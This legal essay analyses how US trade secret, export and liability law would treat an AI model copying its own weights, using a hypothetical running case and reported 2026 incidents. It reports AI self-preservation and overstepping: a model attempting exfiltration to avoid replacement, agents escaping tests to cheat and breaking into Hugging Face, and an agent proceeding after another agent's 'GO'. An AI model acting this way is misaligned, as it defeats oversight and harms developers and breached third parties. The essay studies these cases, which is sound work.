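# When an AI model copies its own weights: trade secret law, export controls and liability in the United States

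## What self-exfiltration is and which facts decide its legal treatment

Self-exfiltration occurs when an AI model copies its own weights to a place outside its developer's control without any person instructing it to. Weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that make up the model. They are stored in very large files, and anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model. Safety researchers have worried about self-exfiltration since at least 2023, mainly because a developer cannot switch off a copy that runs on someone else's machine.

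Three bodies of U.S. law bear most directly on self-exfiltration. Trade secret law, above all the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA), lets the owner of valuable secret information sue when it is wrongfully taken. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) restrict sending some goods, software and technology abroad. General liability law determines which person or company is responsible for harm. These laws developed around people and companies. When software does the copying on its own, it is not obvious that anyone has broken a rule, even if the developer has lost control of its most valuable asset.

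Model weights are valuable because training a leading model takes months of engineering, huge collections of data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, and the weights hold the result in a form that fits on a few disks. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they run, notes that a competitor who gets the weights can reuse the model, retrain it or sell access to it at almost no extra cost. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government might handle AI emergencies, quotes a narrower claim, that the weights are enough to make full use of the model in some cases but not all. Many developers therefore keep their weights private and sell only access (closed-weight models). Others publish theirs for anyone to download (open-weight models), so another copy of those files reveals nothing that was not already public.

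### The idea and its near neighbours

Jan Leike popularized the term in 2023, when he co-led the OpenAI team that worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. His *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023) argued for adding self-exfiltration to the risky abilities that evaluators had begun to measure, such as autonomous replication, hacking, persuasion and long-term planning. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) gives the usual explanation of why a model would exfiltrate itself, even without malice or a fear of death. A model is more likely to finish a task if it keeps running, and spare copies on many computers make it more likely to keep running.

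The same paper describes another route, in which attackers trigger the model into sending its weights to a machine they control. The two events may look alike to a security engineer, but they differ greatly in law because in the triggered case somebody wanted the weights and acted to get them. That is theft by an outsider, though by unusual means, and it belongs with the more familiar scenario in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, where a hostile state breaks into a US developer and steals the weights of a powerful model.

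An employee who leaves with the weights is a closer match because the employee, like the agent, may have been allowed to open the files but not to take them away. Unlike the agent, though, the employee signed a contract, owes the company a duty of secrecy and can be sued. When a user orders the copying, the agent is carrying out a person's decision, and that person is the natural candidate for responsibility.

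Self-exfiltration is most often confused with the escape of an agent whose weights stay where they are. An AI agent is a model plus a harness, the software that calls the model repeatedly, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. A commenter on *But have the weights left the server*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, described the usual arrangement, in which one server holds the weights and runs the model, another keeps the agent's loop going, and a third gives the agent a place to run code. An agent can break out of that third machine, reach the internet and do a great deal of damage without moving any weights. Another commenter pointed out that it can even spread if it gets credentials that let new instances of the harness call the model where it already runs.

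Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview treats self-exfiltration and a persistent rogue deployment inside the company as separate pathways to harm. People can also misuse a model without taking its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes contractors who exploited a flaw to get an access key and used Mythos Preview outside their assigned work. This means of access stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic temporarily lost control over who was using its model, but the weights remained secret because nobody took them.

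### What people have observed up to December 2026

The earliest figures come from staged tests. Willison's *OpenAI o1 System Card* excerpts safety results that OpenAI published for its model o1 in December 2024. In one test, o1 found planted memos that described it as misaligned and due for replacement. In 2% of cases, it tried to exfiltrate what the test presented as its weights and overwrite the new model. Because the set-up was artificial, the figure doesn't indicate how often a deployed model would do this, but the test does show that a model can attempt it without being asked.

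Evidence about ability is stronger and more recent. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues had agents break into deliberately vulnerable machines, copy model weights onto them and start a working replica. A version of the open-weight model Qwen did this with its own weights in 33% of attempts, and a larger version in 6–19%. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%, but both are closed models and were copying Qwen's weights, not their own. Models of the previous generation succeeded in at most 6%. The experiment did not test whether an agent would do this unasked, or whether a closed model could get access to its own weights, which is the hardest step for such a model.

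OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could attack software, with some safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents reached the public internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part. The agents were trying to cheat on the test. They obtained credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories, all belonging to Hugging Face or its users.

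Investigators from the evaluation group METR and from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked inside OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who said that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while.

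Neither OpenAI's first disclosure nor *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the summary it issued with the technical report, reports that any weights left OpenAI or rules it out. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the research model's workloads and locked down the weights. It later moved the weights to restricted storage and began changing their encryption keys. A careful company would take these steps whether or not a copy had got out. METR's inquiry cannot settle the question because it did not cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

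The LessWrong post demanded that OpenAI prove no copy was running elsewhere. Several commenters thought this far-fetched because they knew of no sign of a weights breach and expected the weights to be on separate, better guarded machines. They were probably right. Still, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters on 19 July, and the company had failed to notice the original escape for days, so the demand for a plain answer was reasonable. The public record of this incident contains an intrusion, which raises questions of computer fraud whatever happened to the weights, but no confirmed copy of them.

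Anthropic was more explicit about its own case. OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 test runs, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The prompt stated that the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using. Anthropic states that Claude did not exfiltrate itself in any of the incidents, and that the tests ran on infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems. This is the company's own finding, but the separation makes it credible. The incidents still led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models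 from very low to low in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

In September, Collins (2026) reported in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* that an agent had changed the model it was running on. The harness stayed the same and the weights behind it changed, so this was not weight copying either. None of these episodes is a confirmed case of a closed model exfiltrating its own weights. Attempts in staged tests, working replication in the laboratory, and real escapes from companies have all occurred, but separately.

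### Why the agent itself cannot be the defendant

No US statute treats an AI system as a legal person, meaning a human being, company or other body that can hold rights, owe duties and be sued. The Dictionary Act, which defines common words for all federal statutes, defines "person" to include corporations, companies, associations, firms, partnerships, societies and joint stock companies as well as individuals, unless the context indicates otherwise. The list is open-ended, so the argument that it excludes software rests partly on Congress not having mentioned software, but courts have shown no inclination to add it. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the federal appeals court that hears patent cases held that an AI system cannot be an inventor, because an "individual" in the Patent Act is a human being. That ruling concerns only patents, but a court would be unlikely to find that Congress had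 made software a person in the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) without mentioning it.

An agent cannot sign a confidentiality agreement, pay damages or go to prison. If a statute forbids a "person" to do something, enforcing it requires identifying a human being or company that did it or is legally responsible for it. What the agent wrote while it worked can still be evidence. In Anthropic's incidents, Opus 4.7 recorded that its target was a real company and carried on. A note like that from a human hacker would help a prosecutor convict the hacker, but Opus 4.7 cannot be a defendant.

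Some scholars have proposed changing this in two ways, neither of which is current law. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes the "A-corp", a legal entity through which AI agents would manage a fixed set of assets and make contracts, partly so that there would be something to hold liable. Others would design law-following AI, agents that refuse illegal actions even under orders.

### A running case

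Suppose a US developer keeps the weights of its best model private. It uses the model as an agent to maintain its own computing systems, and for that work it has given the agent credentials for the storage that holds the weights. One night in December 2026, during a routine job, the agent rents a server from an outside hosting company (the host) and copies the weights to it. Nobody has asked it to do this, and it breaks no password and exploits no flaw. Security staff find the transfer in the logs the next morning.

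Small changes to this story change the legal answer, and five versions are worth keeping apart:

- The server stands in Virginia and belongs to an ordinary US hosting company.
- The server stands in Frankfurt. Everything else is the same.
- The server belongs to a foreign firm that the US government has put under sanctions or on an export blacklist.
- There is no rented server. The agent posts the weights to a public repository, where anyone can download them.
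- The weights belong to another company, which paid the developer to train the model and to keep the weights secret.

### The facts an investigator has to fix

Ownership is the first fact to establish, because the DTSA gives the right to sue to the owner of the secret. An investigator will therefore want to see the training contract before the server logs. When Opus 4.6 copied Qwen's weights in the laboratory, it took nobody's secret, because those weights are public. In the last version of the running case, one company's agent moved another company's secret.

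The next fact is how the agent got access and what that access was for. The agent in the running case used credentials its developer had given it, whereas the agents that entered Hugging Face used other people's exposed credentials. Liability under trade secret law depends a good deal on how someone got hold of a secret, so it matters whether the developer gave the agent permission to copy the weights, permission only to read them, or, as is probably most common, a broad set of credentials that nobody had thought about.

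The incidents of 2026 suggest that there will often be no yes or no answer to whether a human told a model to do what it did. OpenAI describes its agents' actions as dangerous and not directed by any human, yet a human had directed the agents to attack something. Anthropic told Claude in a prompt to find a hidden piece of data and set no limits on where to look. Agents also take orders from each other. In one exchange that OpenAI published, an agent stopped because it had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". An investigator therefore needs the prompts, the agent's settings and any messages the agent read. If one of those messages came from an attacker, the case is no longer self-exfiltration.

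The legal treatment depends partly on where the destination machine is, who runs it, and whether that firm is on a restricted-party list. There may be more than one destination. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a run of the replication experiment in which a single agent left copies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Crossing a border was no harder for the agent than moving between machines in the same region. Even if the weights were first copied to a machine in Virginia, they may also be in other countries by the time anyone looks.

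The date of a transfer matters because the export rules have changed quickly. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a January 2025 rule put the weights of the most advanced closed models under US export control for the first time, and the government later rescinded it. A later government letter required one company to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Depending on the date and the developer, the same transfer to Frankfurt could fall under a rule written for weights, under no such rule, or under a letter that binds a single company.

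Finally, the legal treatment depends on who could read the copy. The agent may have encrypted the files and left the key on the system it copied them from, in which case the host cannot read them. It may instead have left them open to the host's staff, or to the whole internet. *How to Count AIs* argues that weights sitting in a folder at a secret web address do not amount to the agent's survival, which depends on whether anyone runs them. But a copy that nobody ever runs can still harm the owner of a trade secret if a stranger is able to open it.

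## Whether the weights are a trade secret, before and after the copy

A developer that sues under the DTSA over an escaped copy has to prove that its weights are a trade secret. The definition is in section 1839 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, and it starts very broadly. Almost any business, scientific or technical information can qualify, including programs and codes, and it makes no difference how the owner stores it. Two conditions then narrow the definition:

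- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret.
- The information has actual or potential economic value because others who could profit from it don't generally know it and couldn't readily find it out by proper means.

Until 2016, the second condition was about what "the public" knew. Congress replaced "the public" with people who can get economic value from the information, a much smaller group for model weights. An owner can therefore lose a secret because its rivals know it, even if nobody else does.

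### Closed, open and shared weights

Closed weights easily meet the second condition. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* cites a reported development cost of more than $2 billion for ChatGPT-5, and a rival with such a model's weights could avoid most of that expense. Outsiders also can't readily work out the weights. Distillation, which trains a second model on the first one's answers, can reproduce some of the first model's behaviour but produces different weights. Breaking into the developer's storage would yield the original weights, but that is not a proper means of obtaining them.

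The developer has to prove this part of the test. In *Comet v. XP Power*, decided in July 2026, the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that a DTSA plaintiff must show that its information was not readily ascertainable. Faegre Drinker's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Trade Secret Burden of Proof, Vacates $40M Verdict* notes that California's trade secret statute puts the burden on the defendant. The heavier burden under the DTSA should rarely matter for the weights of a leading closed model.

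Open weights aren't trade secrets because anyone can download them, and a licence that forbids some uses doesn't make them secret. A company may still have a secret in its own version of an open model. If it fine-tunes Qwen, or trains it further, on private records, nobody else has the resulting weights, so an agent that copied them would be copying something secret.

Developers also keep weights on other companies' machines. This doesn't end secrecy if the arrangement keeps unauthorized people out. In *Juries.AI, Inc. v. Vincent Sheu* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a start-up kept its source code and database encrypted and password-protected on outside storage services. The judge accepted these security measures as reasonable and said that courts had routinely accepted similar ones.

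It is less clear who owns the weights. The statute defines the owner as the person or entity that holds rightful legal or equitable title to the secret, "or license in" it. A cloud company with a licence to run a developer's model could therefore claim to be an owner too, and the definition doesn't require the licence to be exclusive. When a developer fine-tunes a model for a customer, the contract should settle who has title to the new weights. If it doesn't, both may have a case, the developer because it supplied the base model and the labour, and the customer because it supplied the data and the money.

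Ownership of the trade secret is harder to determine if an AI agent did most of the fine-tuning. Beck Reed Riden's *Who Owns an AI-Generated Trade Secret* reports a scholarly proposal that the AI system's owner should own such secrets, but treats the question as open.

In the version of the running case where the developer's customer owns the weights, the customer's precautions matter rather than the developer's, because the statute requires precautions by "the owner". The customer's main precaution was a contract requiring the developer to keep the weights secret. The customer may have a better claim than the developer would have if it owned the weights, because the customer was not the one who was careless with the credentials.

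### What courts have decided about AI and trade secrets

As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether model weights are a trade secret. Lawyers mostly assume they are, and the assumption is sound, but the closest decisions concern other things.

*Juries.AI* comes closest to deciding whether weights meet the definition of a trade secret. The judge found that source code and data-collection methods for an AI that simulates jurors were "squarely within" that definition. But the judge made this finding in a temporary restraining order, based on one declaration from the company's chief executive, before the defendant had answered. Two months earlier, another judge of the same court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, had issued a similar order in *X.AI Corp v. Xuechen Li* (2025) against an engineer who had left Elon Musk's company xAI. That order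 relies on the engineer's confidentiality agreement and on reasons given aloud at the hearing, and its text contains no finding that xAI's files were trade secrets.

xAI also sued OpenAI, which it accused of encouraging its staff to bring secrets with them. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 because, as the Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026) reports, xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI induced or misused anything. She dismissed it again in June, this time without another chance to amend, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). These rulings are about OpenAI's conduct, so they don't help anyone who wants to know whether AI code qualifies.

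When xAI challenged a California law on training data, a federal judge in Los Angeles wrote in March 2026 that datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets. The judge still found xAI unlikely to win on that claim because it had described its data too abstractly, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). A developer suing over weights can avoid this mistake quite easily by naming the exact files.

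It is unsettled whether system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, can be trade secrets. OpenEvidence, which sells a medical chatbot, accused its competitor Pathway of tricking the chatbot into reciting its system prompt. Pathway replied, according to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*, that typing questions into a public interface is lawful reverse engineering. OpenEvidence dropped the case in October 2025 after Doximity, another company it was suing, bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence planned to press the same allegations against Doximity. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) asks whether details that a model gives out freely can be a trade secret. That doubt hardly applies to weights, because users can sometimes coax a chatbot into repeating its instructions but not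 into reciting all its weights.

The fullest test so far was the criminal trial of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied internal documents about the chips and supercomputers that train AI models. His lawyers argued that Google had not taken reasonable measures to keep the documents secret. Over 160,000 employees could open many of them, and some had no confidentiality notice. The defence told the jury that nobody seemed to know how the labelling worked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that the jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts after three hours of deliberation.

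Judge Vince Chhabria later overturned the seven counts of economic espionage but let the seven for trade secret theft stand. The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports that he found the evidence for the theft counts sufficient. But Ding pointed out in his request for a new trial, summarised in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial in US trade secret case* (2026), that the jury had found 97 of the 112 alleged secrets unproved. The number alone doesn't show why. The jurors may have thought Google had guarded those secrets badly, or that the information was already public.

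### Does giving an agent access to its own weights forfeit protection?

Anyone the developer sues in the running case will probably make the serious argument that no careful company would have given an agent credentials for its own weights in December 2026.

By then there had been several public warnings that AI agents could expose confidential information. Ostroff (2026), in *Cos. Must Update Protocols To Protect Trade Secrets From AI*, opens with an agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data to unauthorised employees for two hours. Quinn Emanuel's *Preventing, Detecting and Litigating Trade Secret Theft in the Age of AI* cites press reports from March 2026 of laboratory tests in which agents published passwords and overrode anti-virus software. The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July. Proskauer's *AI Everywhere, Secrets at Risk* (2026) advises clients that reasonable measures must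 now account for agents working without direct supervision. Shumaker's *Chatty Chatbots* goes further and describes leakage as the default behaviour of agents that nobody has explicitly constrained. An AI developer can hardly claim not to have known of the risk, since developers published some of the most alarming test results themselves.

The legal restraints that help protect a secret from employees also don't work on an agent, so a developer has to rely entirely on technical restraints, such as credentials that let the agent check a file's condition but not read it, limits on outgoing traffic, and a person's approval for large transfers. These are ordinary precautions, and a developer that skipped all of them would have trouble justifying that choice.

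The statute requires only reasonable measures to protect a secret, and measures can be reasonable even if they fail. If every successful escape proved them inadequate, no victim of theft could ever sue. In the Ding case, a jury found that some documents were trade secrets even though the defence stressed that a very large number of people had access to them. Giving one agent a password seems limited by comparison. In *Juries.AI*, too, the co-founder accused of keeping the secrets had been able to open all the source code, and the judge did not treat that as a problem.

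A developer could add that it disclosed nothing to anyone, because its own model, running on its own machines, is not another person who could profit from the weights. This distinguishes the running case from *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, in which a user claimed trade secrets in material she had created with ChatGPT and so had disclosed to a different company. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) calls it the first decision to directly address whether putting secrets into a generative AI platform forfeits protection, and discusses it as a case of voluntary disclosure.

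There are also policy arguments on both sides. One lawyer in Bloomberg Law's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* recalls that people in the 1990s expected the internet to destroy trade secrets, but it only "raised the bar for protection". Chambers worries that as this bar keeps rising, companies spend money on defences that they could have spent on invention.

The developer probably has the stronger argument that it took reasonable measures to keep the weights secret, but not by a wide margin. Much depends on what other safeguards stood between the agent and the outside world. If there were access logs, encryption and some control over outgoing traffic, one set of overly broad credentials looks like a lapse in a reasonable system. If the agent could read the weights and send them anywhere, and the developer had already recorded escape attempts by the same model,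 a jury could well decide that there was no reasonable system. A court is unlikely to settle the matter early. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* describes a dispute over insurance software in which a trial judge dismissed a DTSA claim for failing to plead reasonable measures adequately, but the Fourth Circuit found the pleading of secrecy adequate on appeal.

### Whether the secret survives the copy

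A trade secret can survive a leak. The leading statement of this rule comes from the prosecution of William Genovese, who found stolen Windows source code online and sold it to an investigator for twenty dollars. He argued that the code was already public when he got it. In *United States of America v. William P. Genovese, Jr*, the trial judge, Pauley, refused in 2005 to dismiss the charge, reasoning that information released "temporarily, accidentally or illicitly" keeps its protection unless it becomes generally known. Genovese had weakened his own argument by telling buyers in his advertisement that they would have to look hard to find the code elsewhere. The ruling came before trial and under the older wording about "the public", but its reasoning carries over, because protection still depends on how many of the relevant people end up with the information.

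On that logic, if the agent encrypted the files on the private server in Virginia and the host has no key, the weights are clearly as secret as before, because nobody else has learned them. The same is true of the server in Frankfurt, or of encrypted copies in several countries at once.

If the host's staff can open the files, the weights are probably still a trade secret, but that status is at risk. The staff work for only one company and may not know what the files are. The risk is greater if the host is an AI company or passes the files to one, because the statutory test concerns whether the information is generally known to people who could profit from it. Even then, a secret known to one rival is not generally known, but the developer would have difficulty showing that it had spread no further.

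A developer can lose trade secret protection for its weights if they are posted publicly. In the California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004), the secret was the scheme that stopped people from copying DVDs. A program that defeated it appeared online in October 1999. Lawyers for the film industry sent 66 takedown letters in November, and about 25 of the sites complied. By the time the owner sued in late December, hundreds of sites had the program, and protesters were handing it out on disks at the courthouse. The court overturned an order against further posting because the owner had not shown that there was still a secret to protect. It added that posting a secret online does not automatically destroy it. An obscure or short-lived posting may leave the secret intact if potential competitors haven't picked it up.

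*Bunner* applied California's trade secret statute and was not a final ruling on the merits, but it is a good guide to the version of the running case in which the agent posts the weights to a public repository. The developer's best hope is a quick takedown. Weights are very large files, so they spread more slowly than a small program, and if the repository removes them within an hour and its logs record no complete download, the secret has probably survived. If they stay up for a few days, its survival would be hard to believe. People would be as eager to get an escaped frontier model as they were to get the DVD program, and anyone equipped to run it could profit from it.

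A 2026 leak at Anthropic gives some idea of how quickly leaked code spreads. A packaging error exposed more than 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming agent. Venable's *When Proprietary Code Escapes* (2026) reports that the company's first takedown requests were too broad, and *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* says a rewritten version was bookmarked 100,000 times. The notices relied on copyright, so they produced no ruling on secrecy, and the leaked code came from the harness, not the weights.

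The Innovation Attorney argues in *The Claude Source Code Leak* that an owner who accidentally publishes its own secret has failed to take reasonable measures, whatever happens to the copies afterwards. If that is right, it matters a great deal whether self-exfiltration is more like a theft or a packaging error. A defendant would argue that the developer published the weights itself, because the agent was the developer's own tool. Pauley's reasoning supports the developer because it groups accidental releases with illicit ones, but the code in his case had been stolen, so he didn't need to decide about accidents. No court has yet had to choose between these positions.

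Someone who misappropriates a trade secret can still be liable after the secret is lost. *Bunner* discusses *Underwater Storage v. United States Rubber*, a 1966 decision under which a company that had misappropriated a secret and later published it could still owe damages, even if everyone else was free to copy it. This helps the owner only if there is someone to sue. The California court also quoted a judge's 1995 warning that an anonymous or penniless defendant can destroy a trade secret online and leave nobody to hold liable. The judge was writing about human internet users, but an AI agent also has no money to pay damages.

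## Whether the copying is misappropriation or criminal theft of a trade secret

To win under the DTSA, the owner must show both that it has a trade secret and that someone misappropriated it. Under the statute's current definition of misappropriation, the agent in the running case has probably not misappropriated anything, although an employee who did the same thing would have.

### The elements of misappropriation

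Section 1839 of the U.S. Code recognises two kinds of misappropriation. One is acquiring another's trade secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that the acquisition was by improper means. The other is disclosing or using another's trade secret without express or implied consent. For disclosure or use, the person responsible must also fit at least one of these descriptions:

- The person used improper means to learn the secret.
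- The person knew, or had reason to know, that the secret came through someone who had used improper means or who owed the owner a duty of secrecy.
- The person knew, or had reason to know, that the circumstances in which they got the secret created a duty to keep it or to limit its use.
- Before materially changing position, the person knew or had reason to know that the information was a trade secret and had arrived by accident or mistake.

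Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic or other espionage, and breaching a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to breach one. They don't include reverse engineering, independent derivation or "any other lawful means of acquisition". Neither kind of misappropriation requires a motive, so an owner who sues doesn't have to prove that anyone hoped to make money.

### An agent that copies its developer's own weights

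Both kinds of misappropriation require a "person". The chapter that contains the DTSA doesn't define the word, but its provision on conduct abroad refers to offenders who are natural persons or organisations. An AI agent is neither, so its copying is not, by itself, an act by a person.

Treating the agent's act as the act of the company that runs it would not establish misappropriation in the running case, even if courts accepted that attribution. The secret has to be the secret "of another", and here the developer runs the agent, so it would only have copied its own weights, as it does when it moves them between two of its data centres. If the copying isn't attributed to the developer, no person has done it. The claim fails either way, and better evidence about the agent's behaviour would not change that.

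The other elements still matter, because they decide the cases in which a person is involved or the weights belong to someone else.

It is doubtful that the agent acquired anything. It already had credentials for the storage, and a defendant would argue that moving a file from one place to another is not acquiring it. The usual reply is that a copy gives more than access does, because an employee who takes a copy home still has it after the employer cancels the password. This reply is weaker for an agent, which has no place of its own to keep a copy. If it rented the server in the developer's name and with the developer's money, the developer is the host's customer and can claim whatever is in the account, so it would be hard to identify anyone who had acquired the weights.

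Disclosure is the more promising theory. The DTSA doesn't define the word, but in ordinary usage a person who leaves a confidential document where strangers can read it has disclosed it. The host's staff can read unencrypted weights on its server, and anyone can read weights in a public repository. Encrypted weights are different if the key never left the developer's system, because the rules on disclosure and use refer repeatedly to "knowledge" of the secret, and a host that can't decrypt the files has gained none.

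If the copy runs on the new server, there is also a good argument that someone is using the trade secret. In *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera Communications Corp.* (2024), the federal appeals court in Chicago defined use broadly, as any exploitation of a secret that is likely to injure its owner or enrich the defendant. Running an escaped model would probably qualify, since the developer loses control over what its most valuable product does, but merely storing the files probably wouldn't.

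To count as misappropriation, disclosure or use must also be without consent, and consent can be implied. An agent that maintains computing systems may make backups every day, and a developer that gave it broad credentials has arguably consented to much of that copying. That consent is hard to extend to a server that nobody at the company had heard of. The developer could easily settle the question with a written instruction that weights must stay on named machines.

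An AI agent can't make a binding promise, so it has no duty of secrecy to breach. It also isn't a person who knew or had reason to know anything, whatever its notes record. Whether a court could treat those notes as the company's knowledge is part of the attribution question.

### Whether permitted access can become an improper means

The agent in the running case did not break a password or exploit a flaw, so the copying would be improper only if exceeding its permission was enough. The best authority for that view comes from a long dispute over life insurance quotes.

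Compulife, a software company, keeps an encrypted database of insurance rates. Anyone can visit its website and ask for a quote. Some competitors used a bot to request millions of quotes, then put the results on their own sites. In 2020 the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia threw out a judgment in the competitors' favour and ordered new findings, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman* (2020). The court wrote that looking up quotes by hand is "unlikely ever" to be improper, but that using a bot to collect an otherwise infeasible amount of data may well be, according to Crowell Trade Secrets Trends' *Eleventh Circuit Solidifies Protection of Trade Secrets* (2020). The judges compared the bot to aerial photography of a secret visible only from above.

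Compulife won the second trial, and the appeals court upheld that part of the judgment. In *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman* (2024), Judge Brasher explained that conduct can be improper even if it breaks no other law. He relied on a broad test from *Christopher*, the 1970 decision about aerial photography, under which taking a secret without the owner's permission is misappropriation while the owner is taking reasonable precautions.

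That test favors the developer, because permission to maintain a storage system does not include permission to send its contents to a stranger's server. Brasher also quoted the 2020 ruling's statement that a method can be improper even if the owner took no measures against it. A developer could cite that statement if it had guarded its weights against hackers and employees but had never considered that its own agent might copy them.

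The decision has limits, however. Brasher described scraping, the automated collection of data from websites, as often perfectly legitimate, but the competitors' deception troubled him. They had copied the order of Compulife's code so that their requests would work, and one of them had obtained the software by lying in an email. The agent in the running case deceived nobody. Brasher also analysed the claim under Florida's trade secret statute because he considered federal law very similar. He therefore didn't discuss the federal exclusion for "any other lawful means of acquisition", on which a defendant would rely heavily.

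The 2020 *Compulife* ruling drew criticism from the start. McCarthy (2020), in *A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring*, described it as the first federal appeals decision in more than five years to expand liability for scrapers. The Ninth Circuit had narrowed that liability under the federal anti-hacking statute a year earlier. Courts not bound by *Compulife* might therefore decline to follow it.

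More importantly, people directed the bot in *Compulife*. An employee, Moses Newman, supervised the scraping on the orders of two others, and the judgment for about $184,000 in compensation and $368,000 in punitive damages was against human beings. The court had no reason to consider a bot that nobody had sent. *Compulife* helps to show that automated copying can be improper, but it doesn't settle who, if anyone, is responsible when no person directed the copying.

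Small changes to the running case would make the means plainly improper. If the agent had obtained its credentials by giving a security engineer a false reason, that would be misrepresentation, and if it had broken into the storage, that would look like electronic espionage. But in both versions the weights would still belong to the developer whose agent took them, so the developer could show improper means without being able to identify a wrongdoer.

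### An employee who does the same thing

Suppose instead that one of the developer's engineers has the same credentials and copies the weights to a rented server. The engineer is a person, and the weights belong to someone else. The employment contract almost certainly creates a duty of secrecy, and the statute lists breach of such a duty as an improper means, so the engineer's permission to open the files no longer matters.

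The developer could argue that the engineer breached the duty and thereby acquired a copy to keep. If the host's staff can read the files, the developer could also argue that the engineer disclosed them without consent. The first argument is better when the files are encrypted, because the engineer presumably has the key.

The criminal case against Linwei Ding shows that such access can be an ordinary part of a job. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google had authorised Ding to see confidential information about its AI supercomputers because his work required it. He had signed an agreement to hold that information "in strict confidence" and to use it only for Google's benefit. Starting in May 2022, he copied material from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account.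 By May 2023, he had uploaded more than 1,000 files.

Prosecutors alleged that this method helped him avoid immediate detection. They also alleged that a colleague scanned his badge at the office while he was in China, and that he did not mention the earlier uploads when he signed a statement that he had deleted Google's information. None of the charged secrets were model weights, and nobody could copy a frontier model through a notes application. But an engineer with access to weights could breach the same kind of agreement by sending them to a personal server.

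### An agent that takes another company's weights

In the last version of the running case, the weights belong to a customer that paid the developer to train the model and keep the weights secret. Attributing the agent's act to the developer now helps the plaintiff, because it would mean that a company with a duty of secrecy put its customer's secret on an outsider's server without consent.

The developer would reply that it didn't know about the transfer until the next morning, but that defence may be weaker than it sounds. Disclosure in breach of a duty is misappropriation only if the person knew, or had reason to know, that the secret came with a duty. The definition doesn't expressly require the person to know that a disclosure is taking place. The developer signed the contract, so it knew about the duty.

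The developer would have a respectable defense. In *Compulife*, Brasher noted that Florida treats trade secret misappropriation as an intentional tort, and the developer would argue that a company can't intentionally disclose something through an accident it didn't know about. If the contract left ownership of the weights unclear, the developer would also argue that it was a part-owner, so the secret wasn't another's. Still, the customer has a serious claim, unlike the developer in the original version. That claim depends mostly on whether the agent's disclosure counts as the developer's. If a court held that it didn't, the customer would probably have to rely on its contract.

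An agent may also break into an unrelated company and take its weights. The possibility isn't remote, since the agents that entered Hugging Face in July 2026 took limited data and private code. In such a case, the secret clearly belongs to someone else, the owner has not consented, and the intrusion is easily described as theft or electronic espionage. The only doubts are who, if anyone, counts as the person who took the weights and what that person knew.

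The developer's own conduct can remove that doubt. If its staff discover a rival's weights on their system, learn how the weights got there, and decide to study them before telling anyone, they are using a secret that they know came from a break-in. The rival then no longer needs to attribute the agent's conduct to the developer, because its employees themselves chose to use the secret. A developer in this position should isolate the files and call its lawyers.

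### The two federal crimes

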